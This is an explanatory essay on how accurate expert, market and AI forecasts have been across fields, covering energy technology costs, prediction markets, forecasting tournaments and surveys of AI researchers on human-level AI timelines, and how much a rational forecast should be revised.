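*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares expert forecasts with those of trend-based models for six energy technologies. Between 2007 and 2016, experts had given researchers probability ranges for future costs. Meng and colleagues generated matching forecasts from versions of Wright's law and Moore's law, using only the data available at the time, then compared both sets with actual costs in 2019.

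The experts' ranges were too narrow. They contained the actual cost much less often than the models' 90% ranges did. The experts also generally gave narrower ranges than the models for costs in 2030.

Both methods also tended to overestimate costs. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre, the central forecasts were higher than the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The models' central forecasts were usually closer. Unlike the Fed's forecasts or the finance chiefs' predictions, these cost forecasts would have benefited from both wider ranges and a downward shift.

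But a shift of this kind may not work again. The evidence comes from six related technologies over at most ten years, so it is much weaker than evidence from six independent tests. Meng and colleagues think progress probably sped up because the whole energy sector changed as governments supported clean power and markets responded. They don't claim that the faster progress will continue, or that models beat experts in general.

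Past models greatly underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall. Way et al. (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, report that these models projected an average fall of 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, while actual costs fell by about 15% a year. Over the decade, that amounts to a projected fall of about 23% and an actual fall of about 80%. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections for solar panels and batteries have remained too pessimistic.

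Concern for their reputations may be part of the reason. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that "experts risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though solar costs have already fallen that much. But *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind specialists were more optimistic when surveyed again after five years of falling costs.

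It may help to ask experts about a technology's characteristics instead of its future costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each project needs customising. Researchers then look up how quickly the costs of similar technologies fell. When they tried this on wind and two types of solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected range overlapped with actual costs, but they already knew the outcomes, so it wasn't a true forecast.

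### Adoption

Way et al. also note that most energy models underestimated how quickly people would install renewable power. In the best-known case, the International Energy Agency's main scenarios showed annual solar installations staying roughly level for years, while actual installations kept rising. By Wright's law, the two errors reinforce each other, because slower installation means slower learning, which keeps prices higher and discourages installation.

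Some of these numbers were not meant as forecasts. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* explains that many models calculate the best path under assumed costs and policies. But policymakers often use the results as predictions. The paper adds that the spread of solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars is particularly hard to project, because individuals buy them, for reasons that differ between countries.

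Self-driving cars spread more slowly than their promoters expected. In 2016, John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. The technology arrived roughly on schedule, and Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. But in 2021, human drivers still provided nearly all of Lyft's rides. Company leaders have reasons to sound optimistic, so Zimmer's missed prediction is weak evidence about how accurate independent experts are.

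Sometimes a new technology works but customers don't want it. In 1998, Kay gave the example of the automated grocery store, which was technically feasible but which shoppers hadn't asked for. Someone who correctly predicted the technology could still have been wrong about whether stores would adopt it.

### Is there a standard correction?

These records don't show a common direction of error. Solar costs fell faster than experts expected, and nuclear costs were higher. Adoption was faster than forecast for solar power but slower for self-driving cars, and companies have built less green hydrogen and carbon capture capacity than many people hoped. For inventions, the scoring of Kahn and Wiener's list could detect only predictions that were too early. The studies by Fye et al. and Mullins could detect errors in both directions, and neither found that one was clearly more common.

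Correcting for the errors in one of these records could easily have made the next forecast worse. An analyst who moved every technology date later after reading Kahn and Wiener's forecast of human hibernation would have made the solar forecasts even less accurate. Expecting everything sooner because of the solar record would have been a mistake in Lyft's case.

Forecasters were too pessimistic for years about solar panels and batteries, which are small, standardised products that factories make in huge numbers. Someone forecasting a similar product could reasonably expect faster progress than the experts do, and this narrower correction is easier to defend than a broader one. Even then, the trend can falter, as the fall in solar prices did in early 2021 when polysilicon became expensive.

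The evidence for widening forecast ranges is more general, because Kahn and Wiener were apparently overconfident about inventions and energy experts gave cost ranges that were too narrow. Where a long measured trend exists, there is also a case for discounting expert opinion in favour of it. Doing so would have led to solar forecasts of faster progress, so discounting an expert doesn't have to mean expecting a later date.

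The track record that applies to an AI timeline depends on the milestone being forecast. A forecast of when AI will first match human experts is about an invention. HLMI, the survey milestone, also requires machines to be cheaper than human workers, so forecasting it partly means forecasting costs. Neither forecast is about how soon employers will use the machines, so slow adoption by companies is not a reason to move either date later.

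## Do the same forecasters do worse in some fields than in others?

Weather forecasters, economists and futurists have very different records, but they are also different people who answered different questions. Comparing forecasts by the same people, or at least the same markets, in several fields helps show how much accuracy depends on the field itself. Studies that do this find real differences between fields, and also that the same group can be too pessimistic about one technology and too optimistic about another.

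### Why separate scores don't rank fields

A Brier score of 0.15 (on the yes/no scale) can be good or bad depending on how often the events happen. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) gives real frequencies from Kalshi, a US prediction market where traders bet on whether events will happen. The table compares a score of 0.15 with the score from always forecasting the average frequency. The last row is an invented set of rare events.

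| Questions | Share that happened | Score from always forecasting that share | A score of 0.15 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi sports contracts | 41.3% | 0.24 | 38% better |
| Kalshi weather contracts | 24.0% | 0.18 | 18% better |
| Rare events | 10% | 0.09 | 67% worse |

Allowing for how often events happen doesn't make scores from different fields fully comparable. By this measure, the Canadian intelligence analysts beat the baseline by 69%, while the US National Weather Service's forecasts of the next day's rain beat it by only 47% in the cooler months. This probably doesn't mean that Middle Eastern politics is easier to predict than tomorrow's rain, because the analysts wrote their own questions, while the Weather Service had to forecast every day at every station. The two groups also forecast different lengths of time ahead.

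Another approach is to estimate how hard each question was. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives a formula for this:

adjusted score = score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

If the average difficulty is 0.15, a score of 0.15 becomes 0.05 on a question with a difficulty of 0.25, and 0.25 on a question with a difficulty of 0.05. But this adjustment only works if difficulty is measured on a common scale, which is possible if, for example, some forecasters answered questions from both sets. Nobody can do that for the questions Tetlock's political experts and the St. Louis weather forecasters answered.

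### Prediction markets in several fields

Prediction markets cover many fields under the same rules. *The knowability of the future*, by the psychologist Michael Gilead and colleagues, compares about a million forecasts from four platforms with the actual outcomes, across twelve fields and horizons from hours to years. On average, the forecasts were very well calibrated. But the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026).

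Le studied 353 million trades on Kalshi and a second market, Polymarket. On Kalshi, political events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time, while weather events at the same price happened about 69% of the time. So political prices were too close to 50%, and weather prices were too extreme.

The size of the error also depended on how far ahead the forecast was. Le measured it with an exponent like the one Mandel and Barnes used to correct the Canadian analysts. An exponent above 1 means that prices were too close to 50%, and one below 1 means that they were too extreme. For politics, the exponent was 1.83 between two days and a month ahead, so a price of 70 cents corresponded to a chance of about 83%. For weather, it was 0.69 in the last hour but 1.37 more than a month ahead. Prices that far ahead were too close to 50% in five of the six fields.

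These results don't show that people should make their own long-range forecasts more extreme. Like the group averages in the Good Judgment Project, a market price can be underconfident even if most traders are overconfident, and the price also depends on how much risk traders want to take. The people who trade on politics may not be the ones who trade on weather, so comparing fields within one market may mean comparing different forecasters. About half the variation in Le's exponents also seems to be statistical noise.

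### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had many of the same people make forecasts in several fields. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 people forecast threats to humanity over four months. Some were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament had four stages and rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The institute wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade each other, and whether accurate short-term forecasters held particular views about long-term risks.

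Participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. Three of the questions were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes.

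| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How surprising these results are depends on how closely the four outcomes are related. If they were independent, the superforecasters' average probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 30,000 that all four would happen. If they tended to happen together, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%. The domain experts' averages imply about 1 in 500 if the outcomes were independent, and up to 8.6% if they were related. The truth is probably nearer the higher figures, because rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four outcomes. The superforecasters were clearly too pessimistic about this period, but the four results are closer to one large surprise than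 to four separate ones.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

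In these examples, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Moving every technology forecast earlier would have improved the AI forecasts but worsened the climate ones. The climate figures are medians, so we can't tell from them whether the forecasters' ranges were also too narrow.

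Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly in the bottom 3%.

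But individual participants didn't beat two simple baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, which both baselines predict well. Someone who gives a rare event a sensible 3% chance will score slightly worse than someone who rules it out, unless it happens. Over longer periods, some rare events do happen, and in Tetlock's study of nuclear weapons and borders, "no change" was the least accurate forecast at 10 and 25 years.

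Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have been slightly more accurate than a forecast of "no change", but they weren't more accurate than extrapolating the trend. Errors that most participants shared remained in the medians, as the hydrogen and carbon capture forecasts show.

The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy might show whose long-term views deserved more trust, but it found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100. These results don't support discounting the views of either the people most worried about long-term risks or the people least worried about them. Short-term skill may still matter, because 38 questions give only a noisy measure of it.

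The next questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Social scientists against simple rules

Social scientists did not do much better against simple baselines, even when predicting trends in their own disciplines. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two tournaments that the psychologist Igor Grossmann and colleagues ran during the Covid-19 pandemic. Teams of scientists received more than three years of monthly US data on twelve measures, including life satisfaction, political polarization, support for each main party and several kinds of racial and gender bias. They then predicted each month's figure for up to a year. In the first tournament, 86 teams made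 359 sets of forecasts, about four each, which means many teams forecast several trends.

The researchers compared the scientific teams' forecasts with three mechanical ones: the historical average, a straight-line trend and a random walk, which starts from the latest figure and adds random changes like those in the past. The teams clearly beat all three on only one of the twelve measures, the bias in people's stated views about gender and careers. Overall, they were no more accurate than the average forecast of 802 members of the public who saw the same data, although they did better on four measures.

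In a second tournament six months later, 120 teams beat all three baselines on five measures. They had newer data and less time to forecast, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean they had learned from their mistakes. Results for a single field could also change quickly. The scientists had predicted polarization better than the public in the first tournament, but in the second their errors were about twice as large as those of a straight-line forecast. Only one of the most accurate teams from the first tournament was also among the winners of the second, which suggests luck had a large part in winning.

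The pandemic made this a hard test because the scientists were using data from calmer years, but the simple rules had the same problem. Teams did better if they had published research on the subject, included several disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data. These results are a reason to combine expert knowledge with a simple baseline instead of ignoring the experts.

### AI systems as forecasters

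Researchers can also give the same AI system hundreds of questions from different fields. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a public test that uses only questions about events whose outcomes aren't yet known, so AI systems can't have seen the answers in training. The best systems at the time were less accurate than superforecasters.

The gap between superforecasters and AI models then closed quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points and that the best models had improved by 0.015 points in a year. It projected from that trend that the models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems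 were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The highest-ranked came from Cassi AI, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Some are generated automatically from data such as economic statistics and share prices, where a computer can easily look up how often similar changes have happened. AI systems matched superforecasters on these in May. The others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites and often require judgment about unusual events. By July, Cassi's system had become the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on these.

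Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes what this proves. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single round in 2024. Newer AI systems have answered different questions, so the comparison depends on adjusting for the questions' difficulty, and the institute itself says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

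The market questions also have a problem, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. A system could get a respectable score by copying that price, which would show very little about its own judgment. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 clearly beat the price after allowing for the number of tests, and 442 did worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it.

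The forecasting website Metaculus avoids outdated human scores by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, it compared a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. The professionals led by 1.25 points on a scale where zero means equal accuracy, down from about 20 points a year earlier. By summer, the lead was 0.26 points (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Neither 2026 lead was statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, so the best people may retain a small advantage.

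Together, these tests show that the best AI systems are about as accurate as top human forecasters on standard questions over a few months, but not that they are equally good in every field. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the market consensus on a harder set of questions. Its forecasts still added useful information, since combining them with the market consensus was more accurate than using the consensus alone.

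Nobody yet knows how accurate these systems are five or ten years ahead. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that ForecastBench's longer-range questions haven't resolved yet. Older questions aren't a fair test of a current model, because its training data may include the outcomes. The systems may be well calibrated over long periods, but good results over three months can't establish that.

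Predictions about what would happen under a different policy are hard to check because people can observe only one version of history. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes an attempt to get around this with a computer strategy game. Researchers can replay the game many times from the same point, change one decision and see how often each result follows. They can then compare a predicted probability with that frequency, although a game is much simpler than the real world.

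AI forecasters also seem to have trouble predicting AI, as people do. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and then it did. Some experts Alexander spoke to doubt that AI is unusually hard to predict. But if people and AI systems make the same mistakes, their agreement on an AI timeline shouldn't add much confidence in it.

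### The fields compared

The table summarises the main records by field. It doesn't rank the fields, because their questions differ so much in difficulty. The doctors' study didn't test a baseline for survival, so the one in the table is a suggestion.

Overconfidence is common in the fields where researchers measured calibration, except for rain and short-range politics. Recent AI forecasts have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. That is some reason to move short-range AI forecasts earlier, but the evidence covers a few years of closely related progress and is a much weaker guide to the date of human-level AI.

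| Field | Horizon | Calibration | Usual direction of error | Best simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1–3 days | Good | Little consistent bias | Average frequency of rain |
| World population | Decades | Too early to judge | Late to predict turns in birth rates | Recent growth rate |
| Survival of hospice patients | Weeks to months | Not measured | Too optimistic | Typical survival of similar patients |
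| Growth and inflation | 1–2 years | Overconfident, especially about growth | Small overall; growth too high before recessions | Past frequency of recessions; no change in inflation |
| Stock market returns | 1 year | Very overconfident | None clear | Past average and spread |
| Politics (tournament volunteers) | Under 1 year | Good, slightly overconfident | None clear | No change |
| Politics (Tetlock's experts) | 1–5 years | Overconfident | None clear | Recent trend |
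| US social trends | Up to 1 year | Not measured | None clear | Varies by measure |
| Energy costs | Up to about 10 years | Overconfident | Too high for solar; too low for nuclear and green hydrogen | Wright's law or Moore's law |
| Inventions | 10 years or more | Apparently overconfident | None clear | Measured trend, if there is one |
| AI progress | Up to 3 years | Too few independent cases | Too slow | Recent trend, though sometimes too slow |

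## What do AI timeline forecasts say, and how stable have they been?

Published forecasts of human-level AI, or something close to it, range from 2027 to the next century. Much of that spread comes from differences in definitions and wording, but some of it is real disagreement. Many of the dates have also moved by years within a short time. A rational forecaster would revise a timeline too, so these changes alone don't show that the forecasts are unreliable.

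### Early predictions

Some founders of AI research expected machines to match people within a few decades. In 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation.

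People repeat these predictions because they failed, so these examples can't show how often such predictions fail. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, reducing each to a single date. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open. The most common prediction, made by over a third of the predictors, was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

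If experts and non-experts give the same dates, expertise may add little, which would be a reason to discount the experts, or the non-experts may have been repeating what experts said. The collection also leans towards early dates, because someone who thinks human-level AI is two centuries away has less reason to publish a prediction. Surveys reduce this problem by asking researchers who haven't volunteered a date.

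### Surveys of AI researchers

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reposted paper by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, describes a survey from 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups when machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answer for a 50% chance was 2040, while the mean was 2081 because a few people chose dates as late as the year 5000.

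Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has since led four larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Most of the headline dates are for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace's team asked respondents to estimate when this will be feasible, not when companies will adopt it, and to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science before then. Respondents were also told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

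Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace's team fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves and finds the year when the average reaches 50%. A second question is about "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
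|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace (2017) and four co-authors gave the first HLMI result as a 50% chance within 45 years. The date for a 50% chance had hardly changed six years later, when AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) first put it at 2059 and a later analysis of the same survey put it at 2060. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the date became 13 years earlier. The fourth survey, for 2024, had 1,580 respondents, and AI Impacts summed up their view in the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

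The 13-year shift probably reflects a real change of opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) found that it was too large to be sampling error. The 2023 survey invited authors from six venues instead of two, but researchers from the four new venues gave answers similar to those from the original two.

Researchers' forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, though for 11 it moved later. Most task dates had moved later since 2016, even though the date for HLMI had moved earlier.

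### Who answers?

About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited in 2023 took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the team paid respondents, partly to attract people with no strong views.

The remaining biases would shift the forecast in different directions. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and they expect HLMI sooner, so a fully representative sample would give a slightly earlier date. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Some sceptics also decline to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that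 he had declined the 2023 survey. He objected to its emphasis on existential risk and to questions that assumed someone will eventually build HLMI.

Who is invited can affect a survey's forecasts far more than who declines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes an AI Digest survey that used the same definition of HLMI. Its participants had chosen to enter a forecasting exercise about AI, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

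### How much does the wording matter?

In 2023, researchers expected full automation of labour 69 years later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). This gap makes little sense if they understood the questions as written. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue undisrupted. Respondents also answered the question about full automation after questions about specific jobs, including one where they named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make people think of obstacles that they wouldn't when asked about "every task". If so, it's unclear which answer is better, because people who consider particular obstacles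 may be more realistic, or they may fail to imagine how a general technology would overcome many at once.

The answers also depend on whether people supply the date or the probability. The team asked half of the respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half for its chance within fixed numbers of years. The table gives the median raw answers from 2023, as listed by Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

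| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 20 | 30% |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% |

In the top row, people asked when the chance would reach 50% typically said 20 years, but people asked for the chance within 20 years typically said 30%. If the two groups' answers had been consistent, both halves of the experiment would show 50%. Grace and colleagues calculate that the combined date for HLMI was 34 years away among people who were given fixed years, and 17 years away among those who chose the years themselves.

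The first survey had shown the same patterns. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that the typical respondent expected machines to do every task in 40 years, but to do an AI researcher's job only in 50. Among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 0.01% for full automation. These answers suggest that few respondents had a settled probability distribution in mind.

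Headlines mostly use the HLMI date, the earlier of the two. Adamczewski instead combined the 2023 answers to both questions and used the median respondent's curve rather than the average curve. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The HLMI answers alone had given 2031, 2047 and 2110 for the same probabilities. The same survey can therefore yield a central date of 2047 or 2073, depending on which answers analysts use and how they combine them.

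Those decisions also affect the width of the forecast. Taking the median respondent's curve concentrates the probability in fewer years because it gives less weight to unusual views, and Adamczewski has little confidence that it is the better method. It leaves out wide disagreement among respondents, the middle half of whom gave chances from 1% to 60% that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048.

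Anyone using these surveys therefore has good reason to use a wider range of dates than any single wording of the question gives. Moving the whole range earlier or later is harder to justify, because nobody knows which wording gets closest to what researchers would believe after careful thought.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament on existential risk, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The institute surveys the same panel every month to track how individuals change their minds. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, and the institute also surveys members of the public.

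LEAP's participants put more effort into their answers than quick surveys usually get. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and that participants wrote over 460,000 words explaining their forecasts. Most of the superforecasters came from the Good Judgment Project, and the rest had done very well on a public website for geopolitical forecasts.

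The panel gave its dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute's definition of AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

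Unlike HLMI, this milestone excludes physical work and allows the AI to cost more than a person. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) words the milestone differently, as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That version requires more skill on each task, but perhaps on fewer tasks.

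Panelists first estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Panelists then estimated when this will happen, assuming it does. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Reporting this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 would leave out the condition. An expert who gives an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, gives only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 50%). The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall forecast passes 50% at around 2057. These figures are approximate because the calculation multiplies medians that may come from different people. Panelists might also take a while to be convinced, so their agreement could come some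 time after the AI itself.

An earlier LEAP question asked what share of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress at the end of 2030. The institute reported the average answer for "rapid" progress, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) points out that the expected share of panelists who choose a scenario is not its probability. Someone who is sure that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" thinks there is almost no chance that most of them will. The institute then changed its wording, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The question about AGI doesn't have this flaw, because it asks directly for a probability.

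### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, expects much faster progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The group roughly defines this as AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. It would not need to do surgery or plumbing, so it should arrive before HLMI. Its arrival in 2027 would be compatible with HLMI in 2047, but the group expects HLMI much sooner.

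The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. This conflicts with LEAP, whose experts gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. LEAP also requires the AI to be on sale and reasonably cheap, but that can hardly explain a difference this large. LEAP's experts answered six months earlier, before much of the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts was available.

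The group drew on many sources, but the most influential was a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had published forecasts from their own model, and even the most aggressive one, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November.

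If that distribution had been right, a surprise this large would have come up less than once in 25 such forecasts. The model missed badly, but this is only one forecast, and the 1.7 is an uncertain estimate. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2 times, and the model would have done much better.

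This single miss doesn't show whether the model's central estimate was too low or its range too narrow. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion, then made new forecasts. Several simpler methods, most of which extended recent trends, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their existing model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs in which AI was already multiplying progress by 1.7. The methods share assumptions and some data, including Anthropic's figures on its own work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

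Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Do such reversals show that a forecaster is guessing?

### How much should a rational forecast move?

A forecaster who gives human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 but expects to say 40% next year already has a reason to say 40% now. A rational forecaster's probability will change as news arrives, but the expected change is zero, because the possible increases and decreases cancel out when weighted by their probabilities.

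This rule applies to probabilities, not to medians. A forecaster who always gives human-level AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in the next year has a median 20 years away. Each year it doesn't arrive, the median date moves one year later. An observer would see the forecaster keep saying "20 years" and always be wrong. But the forecasts are not irrational, because the steady delays are balanced by the small chance each year that the AI arrives long before the median. So the many forecasts of "15 to 25 years" in Armstrong and Sotala's collection don't by themselves prove bad reasoning.

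The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned the rule into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). For a yes/no question, they measure two things:

movement = (new probability − old probability)²

uncertainty = probability × (1 − probability)

Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when the forecast is 50%, and it is zero once the answer is known. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster's expected total movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. People who change their minds should therefore, on average, become surer by a matching amount.

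A forecaster might give HLMI a 20% chance of arriving by 2040, which makes the uncertainty 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. In this example, progress over the next year will be either fast, which would raise the forecast to 40%, or slow, which would lower it to 10%. The expected change is zero only if fast progress has a one-in-three chance.

| Progress | Chance | New forecast | Movement | New uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
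| Fast | 1/3 | 40% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Slow | 2/3 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Average | | 20% | 0.02 | 0.14 |

On average, the forecast moves by 0.02 and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.16 to 0.14. If progress is fast, though, the forecaster becomes less certain, so a single revision that raises uncertainty does not show that the forecaster is irrational.

A long series of reversals is stronger evidence of a problem. Suppose the forecast then swings from 40% to 60% and back three times. Each swing adds 0.04 (0.2 squared) to the total movement, so the six add 0.24, yet the forecaster is exactly as uncertain as before. That is as much as a forecast starting at 40% should move, on average, until the question is settled. The forecaster has probably overreacted to news, so the latest forecast should get less weight and the forecaster's earlier ones more. Too little movement can also indicate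 a problem, for example when someone becomes nearly certain without having learned much.

### Have AI timelines moved too much?

The 13-year change in the HLMI surveys is less dramatic by this measure. The 2022 survey gave a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, and a straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047. The 2023 survey gave 50% by 2047. The movement is 0.17², or about 0.03, which is roughly an eighth of the 0.22 that a forecast starting at 33% should move in total before its question is settled. Changes of this size every year until 2047 would add up to far too much movement, but new evidence could easily justify a single one.

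The AI Futures Project's revision was larger. In the distribution that Forethought published earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's chance of AI matching top experts passed 10% in 2027 and reached 27% by 2028. The group now gives a 35% to 65% chance of a similar milestone before 2028. A move from 15% to 50%, for instance, adds 0.12 to the sum of squared changes, nearly all of the 0.13 that a forecast starting at 15% should accumulate on average before it resolves. But that average combines many small declines with a few large jumps. A rational forecast that starts at 15% can climb to 50% at some point in up to 30% of cases, so a single jump of this size isn't strong evidence of overreaction either.

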